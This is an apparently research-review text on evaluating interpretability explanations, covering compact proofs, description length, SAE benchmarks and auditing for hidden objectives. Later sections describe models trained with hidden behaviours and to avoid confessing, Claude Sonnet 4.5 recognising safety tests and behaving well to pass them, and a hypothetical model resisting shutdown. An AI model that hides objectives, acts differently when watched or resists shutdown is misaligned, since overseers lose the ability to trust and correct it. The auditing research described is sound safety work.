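Someone who understands how a network works should be able to prove that it is usually right without trying every input. For a program that adds two-digit numbers column by column, checking 200 cases is enough, one for each pair of digits with and without a carry. Verifying a program that looks up each sum in a stored table requires checking all 10,000 entries.

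Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned this idea into a metric. The researchers use their explanation to write a program $C$ that reads a network's weights and returns a number. They also prove that, for every possible network $M$ of the same design,

$$C(M) \le \text{accuracy}(M)$$

The program $C$ returns a guaranteed lower bound on the model's accuracy. The length of the proof is the amount of calculation $C$ needs, and its tightness is the bound divided by the true accuracy. A program that always returns 0 gives a very short proof but a useless bound. A program that tries every input gives the exact accuracy but needs the most calculation. A good explanation of the model should give a tighter bound for the same amount of calculation, or the same bound for less.

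Because the inequality holds for every network, a false explanation can't raise the bound above the true accuracy. Circuit scores have no such limit, and some exceed 100%. The proof must also use the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out, whereas a circuit test typically replaces the omitted parts with averages or values from another prompt.

### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tested the method on small transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are about 17 million possible inputs. Each transformer has one attention head and no MLP. Across 151 of them, trained from different random seeds, the average accuracy was 99.92%.

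The head attends more to larger numbers, almost regardless of their order, and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. If the two largest numbers are 30 and 29, and the others are much smaller, the head gives 77% of its attention to 30 and 23% to 29, so its output favors 30.

The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies that use this explanation to different degrees. The main ones compare as follows:

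| Proof | What it uses | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | The separate paths through the network, and the fact that order hardly matters | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | The same, plus the fact that attention grows with a number's size | 2 million | 70.2% |

The cubic proof works because the head outputs a weighted mixture of what it copies from each position. For the input 5, 12, 40, 7, the proof checks simpler inputs that keep the largest and last numbers but contain at most one other number, such as 5, 5, 40, 7 and 12, 12, 40, 7. Gross and colleagues show that if the network is right on all of these, it must also be right on the original input. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power, and storing intermediate results saves much more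 calculation.

The sub-cubic proof avoids considering three numbers together. For instance, it treats all sufficiently small numbers alike and assumes that the input contains whichever of them would most hurt the model's accuracy. This takes less computation, but the proof has to allow for combinations that can't occur.

Suppose a network's lead for the right answer is the sum of two parts that both depend on the last number. If the last number is 3, the parts are 10 and 0, and if it is 8, they are 0 and 10, so the lead is always 10. A proof that takes the worst case of each part separately gives a bound of 0, because it combines the first part's value for 8 with the second part's value for 3. If the researchers know that the second part depends almost entirely on the last number, they can move its average for each last number into the first part before taking the worst case, which brings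 the bound back to about 10. Without this step, the sub-cubic proof guarantees only 34.9% accuracy for roughly the same amount of calculation.

The bound also depends on how well the explanation fits. Gross and colleagues measured how closely each network's attention followed the simple pattern of favouring larger numbers. For one type of proof, the networks that followed it more closely tended to get tighter bounds from proofs of the same length. This is good evidence that the bound tracks something about the explanation, though the fit accounted for only about 41% of the variation in the bounds between networks. Gross and colleagues had already found the explanation by ordinary inspection, and they acknowledge that the proofs didn't lead to qualitatively new insights.

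### How small errors add up

The method works poorly when an explanation leaves many small errors. In these transformers, the attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. The simple pattern describes the final product very well because it is about 620 times as strong as the next largest pattern. But multiplying the full matrices takes a lot of computation, so a shorter proof would simplify each matrix first and then have to assume that the leftover errors combine in the worst possible way. When Gross and colleagues tried this, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the bound worthless.

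Suppose a signal passes through ten steps, and each could be wrong by 5% in either direction. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the typical total error is about 16%. If every step errs upward, the signal ends up 63% too large. After fifty steps, the typical error is about 35%, but in the worst case the signal is more than eleven times its correct size.

A proof could rule out the worst case if researchers could explain why the errors cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation, because the errors have no structure to describe. A large language model has many more places for such errors to build up, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi say nobody yet knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models.

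One possible response, which Gross and colleagues suggest, is to estimate the typical effect of errors instead of their worst possible effect, but this would give up the guarantee. Another, which Jaburi and others have begun to explore, is to fine-tune a network until it matches its explanation more closely. The proof would then apply to the altered network, so it would provide little evidence about how the original one worked.

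### Two accounts of the same networks

Compact proofs have helped with the disagreement that Lan and colleagues use to argue for auditing. It concerns small networks that learn to combine shuffles of five cards. There are 120 such shuffles. The network receives two and has to output the single shuffle equivalent to doing one after the other. Mathematicians call the set of shuffles a group, and combining them is the group's operation.

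Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argued in *A Toy Model of Universality* that the network multiplies matrices. Turning a clock's hand by two hours and then by three is the same as turning it by five, and multiplying the matrices for the first two turns gives the matrix for the five-hour turn. Shuffles also have matrices that combine this way. They proposed that the network looks up a matrix for each shuffle, multiplies the two, and compares the result with the matrix of every possible answer. The evidence was fairly strong. In the main network, two patterns predicted by the theory explained 84.8% of the variance in the output scores, and ablating the rest didn't change the loss.

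Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same kind of network in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and found almost no evidence of matrix multiplication. They argued that the neurons sort shuffles into sets called cosets, such as all the shuffles that move card 1 to position 5.

A single neuron can test whether card 1 ends up in position 5 after both shuffles. The first shuffle moves card 1 to some position $k$, and the second moves whatever is in some position $m$ to position 5, so card 1 ends up there only if $k = m$. The network assigns the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five possible values of $k$, and the same numbers with opposite signs to the values of $m$. The two numbers sum to zero exactly when $k = m$. Together, 25 such tests, one for each pair of card and position, identify the answer.

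Stander and colleagues also tested their account by intervening on the network. They predicted that reversing the sign of one shuffle's contribution would ruin the network's accuracy, because the numbers would no longer cancel, but that reversing both would do no harm. Accuracy fell to 0% when they reversed one sign and stayed at 100% when they reversed both. They also correctly predicted that swapping the two inputs' representations would ruin accuracy, and that replacing the neurons' usual activation function with the absolute value would lower the loss.

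However, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found the same pattern of results in networks that can't rely on cosets. They trained networks to add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no smaller subgroups that give useful cosets. Reversing one sign still reduced accuracy to 0%, reversing both left it at 99.7%, and using the absolute value still lowered the loss. The intervention results are therefore also consistent with other algorithms.

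Wu and colleagues found that both earlier accounts were partly right. The easiest case to picture is four cards, one for each corner of a tetrahedron. Every shuffle corresponds to a rotation or reflection that moves the corners the same way, and a matrix describes that movement, as Chughtai and colleagues thought. But each neuron's input from a shuffle depends only on where one corner goes, so it is the same for every shuffle in a coset, which fits Stander and colleagues' account. For five cards, the network uses similar arrangements of points in four or more dimensions. Wu and colleagues also found that the network has at least one neuron for every pair of points, which helps explain how the neurons work together, something neither earlier account had done.

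This also explains why networks learn some matrices much more often than others of the same size. One set of four-by-four matrices needs an arrangement of 5 points, or 25 neurons, while another needs 10 points, or 100 neurons.

To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues built an idealised network that followed each one exactly. They calculated how far the right answer leads in the idealised network, and how much the real network's scores could differ from it. If the right answer leads by 10 and the difference can't exceed 6, the real network must be right. If the difference could be as large as 12, the proof can't count that input, even if the network gets it right. They tried this on 100 networks:

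| Explanation | Average accuracy proved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None (brute force) | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Cosets | 0% | Not given |
| Combined account, all networks | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Combined account, the 55% of networks without a known deviation from it | 91.7% | Not given separately |

Neither of the earlier accounts gave a useful bound by itself. The matrix account does not explain how the network multiplies the matrices. The coset account does not specify which numbers the neurons assign, so the proof has to assume unfavorable ones.

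The 0% doesn't show that the coset account is false. Its description of individual neurons holds in every network Wu and colleagues examined. They acknowledge that their proof may have made unnecessarily harsh assumptions about the account, since nobody has a mechanical way to turn an informal explanation into a proof. They also had more reason to find a good proof for their own explanation than for a rival's. A low bound may therefore only reflect a poor proof, although a high bound is still strong evidence for an explanation.

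The combined account gave a bound near 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others. When the researchers inspected the failures, they found that many of these networks deviated from the account, for example by leaving out some pairs of points. Both of the earlier observations about neurons also held in these networks, so checking them would not have revealed the deviations.

### Counting bits

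A looser way to charge for length is to add up the bits needed to state an explanation $E$ and the bits needed to correct its mistakes on some data $D$:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L(E) + L(D \mid E)$$

The minimum description length principle says that the best explanation has the smallest total length, counting both the explanation and the data encoded using it. Suppose a network answers yes or no to 1,024 questions, so a plain list of its answers takes 1,024 bits. Identifying any one question takes 10 bits, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$.

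| Explanation | Bits to state it | Mistakes | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 60 | 30 | 60 + 300 = 360 |
| More detailed rule | 150 | 5 | 150 + 50 = 200 |
| Perfect rule | 400 | 0 | 400 |

The detailed rule gives a shorter total description because its extra 90 bits save 250 bits of corrections. Making the rule perfect would add more bits than it saved. Unlike a compact proof, this total counts only mistakes that occur in the data, so errors that usually cancel add few bits. However, it gives no guarantee about other inputs.

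In 2024, Kola Ayonrinde, Michael Pearce and Lee Sharkey applied the principle to SAEs in *Interpretability as Compression*. The usual sparsity measure, $L_0$, only counts the active latents, while description length also charges for saying which ones they are. With $F$ latents in the dictionary and $b$ bits for the strength of each active one, a simple code needs

$$L_0\,(\log_2 F + b)$$

bits for each activation. Suppose one SAE has 1,024 latents with 20 active, and another has about a million latents with 16 active. The second is sparser. But at 8 bits per strength, the first needs 20 × (10 + 8) = 360 bits and the second needs 16 × (20 + 8) = 448. If both reconstruct the activations equally well, the smaller dictionary gives the shorter description, even before counting the cost of stating the dictionary itself. The formula also penalises an SAE that is only a giant lookup table.

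When the researchers trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits, latents for substantial line segments gave shorter descriptions than latents for whole memorised digits or tiny fragments. This result is sensible, but images of digits are a much easier test than a language model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi claim that description length also gives a principled way to choose the size of an SAE, avoids splitting one feature into needlessly many, and makes the explanation unique. The last claim seems too strong in general, because in a network with two identical pathways, the circuits $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ have the same length.

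A short description of an activation can also include information that the network does not use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that some latents help reconstruct the activation but have little effect on the model's output, and they consider it an open question how to find the latents that matter causally.

Parameter decomposition avoids this problem by describing the network's weights instead of its activations. Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues introduced one version in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). They write the weights as a sum of components,

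$$W = \sum_c P_c$$

and train the components to meet three conditions. They must add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. The last two conditions keep the description short. In several toy networks with known mechanisms, the method recovered those mechanisms, including some spread over more than one layer.

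It was also slow and sensitive to its settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey addressed this later in 2025 with *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, which randomly removes parts of the weights during training to learn which ones each input needs. It handled slightly larger networks and recovered the known mechanisms more accurately. Both papers rely mainly on toy networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew. Recovering known mechanisms is better evidence than a low description length alone, but it doesn't show that a language model's weights divide up as neatly.

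### Which kind of simplicity

Simplicity is one of several properties that philosophers look for in an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect these properties into a framework of explanatory virtues, which they define as signs that an explanation is likely to be true. The framework draws on Bayesian statistics, the philosophers Thomas Kuhn, Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, and the physicist David Deutsch. The three virtues they consider most important for choosing between valid explanations are simplicity, fruitfulness (predicting data that wasn't used to construct the explanation) and being hard to vary.

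An explanation is hard to vary if nobody can easily adjust it to fit whatever happens. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define this as being at a local maximum of

$$\log P(D \mid E) - k(E)$$

where $k(E)$ is the explanation's complexity. Measured in bits, this is the total description length with its sign reversed. By this definition, a hard-to-vary explanation is one whose description no small edit can shorten.

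Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate compact proofs highly and criticise circuit research for usually explaining one task at a time. Induction heads, which help with many tasks, are an example of a component that a more unified explanation could use. Such an explanation can have a shorter description length if researchers measure it across many tasks together, because they then have to describe a shared component only once. The ratings are judgements on a three-level scale, and they cover methods that Ayonrinde and Jaburi helped to develop, so the ratings are more useful as a list of things to check than as a ranking.

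Simplicity has several measures, which can rank the same explanations differently. Of the two SAEs above, one is simpler by the number of active latents and the other by the number of bits. The number of bits also depends on the language used for the description. "Yes if the number is prime" is a short rule in a language with a word for primes, but the rule is longer if it has to define them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore define length relative to a background theory, which covers what the reader already knows.

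Switching languages can change the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two. This bound helps when one explanation is vastly shorter than another. But if the translator takes 500 bits, a 20-bit advantage in one language could disappear in the other. A researcher could even invent a word for exactly what the network does and claim a one-word explanation. Fixing the language in advance and counting the length of every new definition would prevent that, but someone would still have to choose the language.

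Short descriptions can also be hard to understand. In their companion paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file is shorter than the original but not obviously easier to understand. They count a compression as an explanation only if it helps people understand something, so researchers still have to measure understanding in some other way.

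## Usefulness on practical tasks as the measure

One way to measure understanding is to see what people can do with it. A mechanic who understands why a car won't start should fix it sooner than one who doesn't, and the owner can judge the result without knowing about engines. Researchers can likewise test whether an explanation of a language model helps someone with a practical task, such as recognising harmful requests or finding a flaw planted in the model. The score then doesn't depend on anyone's view of what a good explanation is. Casper and other critics of judging explanations by intuition had asked for such tests.

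Most of the large comparisons have involved SAEs. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, argue that if SAEs help people understand networks, they should improve performance on some real task that is hard to fake.

### What makes a comparison fair

A score on a practical task means little without a baseline. Researchers need to compare the SAE with a strong, simple method, and have to put as much effort into improving that method as into improving the SAE. They should also choose the task before seeing any results, because an SAE tested on twenty tasks may well beat the baseline on one by luck.

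Kantamneni and colleagues imagine someone who has a collection of ordinary methods, tries them all on validation data and uses whichever does best. They then add SAE methods to the collection and measure the gain on separate test data:

$$\Delta = \text{test}(\text{best of } B \cup S) - \text{test}(\text{best of } B)$$

Here $B$ is the set of ordinary methods, $S$ is the set of SAE methods, and "best" means best on the validation data. The gain can be negative. If the best ordinary method scores 0.90 on validation and 0.91 on the test, while an SAE method scores 0.92 and 0.89, this person will switch to the SAE and lose 0.02 on the test. Choosing the method by its test score would hide this loss and, with many SAEs to choose from, would also favor SAEs that scored well by chance.

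### Probes on latents and ordinary probes

The researchers collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions about text, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. They recorded the activations of Gemma 2 9B at the last token of each text. They applied five ordinary methods, from logistic regression to small neural networks, directly to these activations. The SAE probes used only the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. SAEBench uses similar probes, but to compare SAEs with each other.

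With up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe did best on the validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. The researchers had hoped that SAEs would help more when the data were poor, because a probe that can use only a few meaningful latents has less opportunity to learn noise. But SAEs gave no average advantage with as few as two training examples, with very unequal numbers of "yes" and "no" examples, or with wrong labels on up to half of the examples.

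SAE probes also tended to do worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts. In one case, a latent described as "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase "living room" in English almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.99. When the researchers translated the texts into French, the score fell to 0.64 because the latent isn't active on the French phrase.

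An earlier study by Anthropic researchers had found a slight advantage for SAE probes that use each latent's highest activity anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets, and the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes were still reading only the last token. The researchers therefore built an ordinary probe that reads the whole text:

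$$\sum_t w_t\,(x_t\cdot v), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{x_t\cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s\cdot q}}$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$. The probe learns a vector $q$ that picks out the important tokens and a vector $v$ that defines what to look for in them. With this baseline included, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes this as a pattern in which SAEs kept producing promising results that disappeared when the researchers, who had wanted SAEs to win, tried hard to find a strong baseline.

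SAEs did help find mistakes in the data. One latent that is active on ungrammatical text often conflicted with the labels in a well-known grammar dataset, and in those cases the labels were frequently wrong. A majority vote of three language models differed from a quarter of the labels. Logistic regression could also identify the faulty labels, but it was considerably less accurate than the single latent on the mislabelled sentences.

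In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar comparison on a task more relevant to safety, recognising when a user wants help with something harmful. They chose this task because success is easy to measure, other people care about it, and they expected SAEs to have an advantage. The hardest test prompts contained jailbreaks (wordings meant to bypass a model's safety training) absent from the training data. Others only looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous instruction.

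Smith and colleagues found that an ordinary probe detected new kinds of jailbreaks better than a probe on a few SAE latents. They had expected the ordinary probe to pick up quirks of the training data and do worse. It scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single latent couldn't fit even the training data. A probe on about 20 latents fit the training data and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap between single latents and the ordinary probe.

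Part of the problem is that SAEs discard information. When the researchers trained an ordinary probe on the original SAE's reconstruction instead of the real activation, its score fell by 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. Testing only on familiar kinds of prompt can therefore make a reconstruction seem good enough.

The scores also don't reflect one way the SAEs were useful. In an early version of the task, one of the best latents seemed to respond to question marks, and the researchers realised that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They corrected the data, which probably helped the ordinary probe as well. They still gave SAE research a lower priority, because other groups had reported negative results on other tasks and SAEs had known faults such as feature absorption.

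### Recognising a concept and producing it

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared many methods on two tasks. In the detection task, a method must recognise whether a text involves a given concept. In the steering task, it must make the model work the concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction. The benchmark uses 500 concepts from SAE labels for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B.

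A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept ($c$), for following the instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give a score of 1.5, but a 0 on any of the three makes the score 0, so a method can't score well just by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" over and over.

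| Method | Detection (area under the ROC curve) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting: ask a model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA: fine-tune a small addition to the weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1: learn one direction for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means: subtract the average activation without the concept from the average with it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
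| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting the words in the text | 0.914 | – |

Prompting was by far the best way to steer. The methods ranked very differently on detection and steering. A linear probe was one of the best detectors but steered worse than anything else in the table. Choosing SAE latents with labelled examples greatly improved detection but didn't improve steering. A method's success at detection is therefore weak evidence that it can control the model.

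Success at detection in this benchmark is also weak evidence about the model's internal workings, because counting words, which requires no access to the model, scored 0.914.

The SAEs' low scores may partly come from bad labels. If a latent is labelled "baseball" but represents sports scores, turning it up will fail the test even if it controls sports scores perfectly. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, therefore labelled latents by comparing each one's activity with the tags people had put on their own Stack Exchange posts, and kept up to 50 of the best matches from each forum. With these labels, steering in several forums scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still below prompting.

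This is a considerable improvement, but the comparison with LoRA favours the SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only concepts for which an SAE had a suitable latent, whereas the LoRA score was measured on AxBench's original concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new concepts than on the old ones, and LoRA might have too. Their better evidence is that the latents mostly produced the concepts named in their new labels, even when the researchers hadn't selected those latents for their effect on the output.

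### Looking for a hidden objective

Researchers who probe or steer a model know which concept they want, but those studying a model that might be dangerous often don't know what to look for. An auditing game imitates the second situation. In one that Anthropic researchers ran in 2025, some of them fine-tuned a model to have a hidden objective, and others, who didn't know what it was, tried to find it.

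Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists extracting a hidden goal among the tasks for which SAEs have proved useful. But Samuel Marks of Anthropic, who worked on the auditing game, later wrote that semantic search, which finds texts by their meaning, had turned out to be a good baseline. He concluded that making sense of training data without interpretability is easier than the researchers had realised. The SAEs may have helped the auditors, but the game is weaker evidence that auditors need them.

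A single game also depends heavily on one model and a few people. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to investigate. Each was a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country. For each behaviour, they used two ways of teaching it and two ways of training the model not to confess. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

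With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most effective tools did not need access to the model's activations. The best one raised the success rate to 58.0% by having a second language model write many different openings, which the target continued as plain text. Tools that read or changed activations helped with one group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessing. For this group, the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. SAEs helped little with any group, and steering the target towards honesty lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%.

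The comparison was uneven, however, because the SAE tool showed the agent activations from 50 general prompts, while the best tools generated new prompts on topics the agent could suggest. If a model favours a country only in conversations about foreign policy, the relevant latent may never be active on general prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools produced good evidence by themselves but didn't help the agent. The agent might underuse a tool, fail to separate signal from noise, or fail to turn the evidence into a hypothesis, so its success rate can be low even when the tool gives it accurate information.

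*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) also found that methods with access to a model's internals did better than questioning the model directly, but worse than the best methods without that access. One model in the study hides a secret word and can refuse a direct request for it without representing the word, so there may be nothing in the activations to find. The study also reports that a training flaw had biased one model's activations towards its secret, which made the internal methods look unrealistically effective.

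Results like these depend on how researchers plant the behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tested models that researchers had given a bias. The more often a model put its bias into words, the more often auditors without internal access found it, with a rank correlation of 0.79. A benchmark of models that often reveal their bias this way will therefore favour methods that only need to read what the model writes. AuditBench gives no sign of the relative advantage that internal tools might have on models that reveal less. On its models with the stronger training against confessing, tools that had helped on easier models often made the agent less successful.

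### An audit before release

Anthropic also used internal evidence in a real audit before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The model's rate of misbehaviour on existing safety tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and chose the most ethical action to pass them. When a team led by Jack Lindsey took the model's activations and subtracted a direction for awareness of being tested, the misbehaviour rate rose to about 8%.

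Google DeepMind sees this as a model of what interpretability can contribute. Researchers partly repaired tests that had stopped working, although they understood very little about how the model recognises a test. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. SAEs did not produce a better one, despite the work that had gone into finding cleaner directions.

The 8% is still hard to interpret. Wu and colleagues found that stronger steering always made models worse at following instructions, so some of the misbehaviour might come from general damage to the model. Google DeepMind acknowledges that ruling out such side effects is a core difficulty. It would help to compare the result with steering along directions of the same size for ideas unrelated to tests.

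### Whether to change course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Neel Nanda leads, gave up complete reverse engineering as its main aim, and its account of why opens with the Sonnet 4.5 audit. The team now starts from a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI and looks for a task on current models that would show progress towards it. It recommends trying prompting, probing and steering before anything more complicated. It still welcomes exploratory research within a time limit, after which it says researchers should use a task to check what they think they have learned.

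The team most regrets spending much of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity in SAEs. Nobody could say how small the reconstruction error had to be, or what reducing it would make possible. The team still recommends SAEs for discovering things that nobody thought to look for. It also warns that tasks are themselves proxies. For example, a lie detector that recognises only an explicit thought such as "I should lie now" could get a perfect benchmark score and miss real strategic deception.

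Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, want a much larger change. They compare neural networks to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following individual molecules. They argue that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, so any explanation short enough for a person to grasp has to omit almost everything. It will tend to omit unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They add that saliency maps, feature visualisations and SAEs all caused excitement and then disappointed, and they describe the returns from more than a decade of work as "roughly nonexistent". They would put more effort into representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons and use them to change a model's behaviour.

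Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument about length is convincing against a complete explanation of a large model, but less convincing against an explanation of one behaviour, which can properly leave out most of the network. Representation engineering can also do worse than simple baselines. In AxBench, one of its methods, linear artificial tomography, scored 0.127 on steering, compared with 0.165 for SAEs and 0.894 for prompting. But the best practical success described here, the Sonnet 4.5 audit, partly supports Hendrycks and Hiscott, because the direction it used is much closer to representation engineering than to reverse engineering.

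Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies to sceptics in general. He points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists are still trying to understand. He also thinks that engineering eventually needs theories, as structural engineers need models of wind. As evidence that analysis has practical benefits, he notes that the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers.

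That is a good example because the discovery was about a mechanism. But Potts also counts research that is interpretability only in a broad sense, such as studies of how transformers keep track of word order. If any careful study of a network counts as interpretability, then interpretability has certainly been useful, but this is little evidence that work on circuits or SAEs in particular has been.

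Potts concedes most of the critics' claims about safety. When GPT-4o became extremely flattering, people noticed from its behaviour, and developers fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, they got neither a warning nor the solution from mechanistic analysis. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on adversarial testing in the near term. He would also invest seriously in interpretability, because he expects those tests to start failing as the stakes rise.

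### When usefulness and correctness come apart

A wrong explanation can be useful. In the nineteenth century, many reformers who thought that foul air caused cholera campaigned for sewers, which reduced the disease by keeping sewage out of drinking water. Steering can also succeed when the explanation behind it is wrong. If the direction that researchers subtracted from Sonnet 4.5 represents caution in general, removing it could increase misbehaviour as they predicted, even though their label for it would be wrong.

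A correct explanation can also be useless for the chosen task. Marks argues that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into the model's concepts, a probe on a few latents might not generalise much better than an ordinary probe. He thinks the probing experiments really tested whether classifiers generalise better when they use only a few concepts. Smith and colleagues came to share some of this doubt. The model may have no simple concept of harmful intent, since what counts as harmful depends partly on who labels the prompts. But an ordinary probe found a direction that works on new jailbreaks, so they still count the result against SAEs as a practical tool.

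How much a failure should change anyone's mind depends on how surprising it would be if the explanation were right. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an SAE has found the right features, and that wrong features would help with a task 10% of the time. If the right features would help 90% of the time, a failure reduces the 50% to

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9} = 10\%$$

If the features start with a 50% chance of being right, and wrong features would help 10% of the time while right ones would help only 20% of the time, a failure lowers that chance only slightly, to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.9), or 47%. Marks objects that probing resembles this case. Several failures on different tasks are stronger evidence than one, but only if the right features would have been likely to help with at least some of them.

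Marks would prefer tasks in which someone uses what the latents mean. In one experiment, he and his colleagues started with a classifier that predicted people's professions from short biographies but had learned to rely on gender. A person read descriptions of the latents and removed the latents related to gender, without needing any labelled data that separated gender from profession. A simple alternative, deleting gendered words from the text, also worked well. Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought, but he still expects interpretability to help where nobody can collect the data to separate two possibilities, such as whether a model gives the answer it believes or the answer it thinks the user believes.

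Success in a fair comparison is evidence that a tool helps a certain kind of user with a certain task more than the alternatives tested. To support a claim about how the model works, the explanation also has to predict something that rival explanations don't. Google DeepMind suggests looking for the smallest change to a prompt that would alter the model's behaviour in a predictable way. Suppose a model resists being shut down, and researchers think the cause is one ambiguous sentence in its instructions. If they clarify only that sentence and the resistance stops, while equally large changes to other sentences have no effect, they have good evidence for their explanation. If they rewrote all the instructions, the resistance might also stop, but they would learn much less about its cause.
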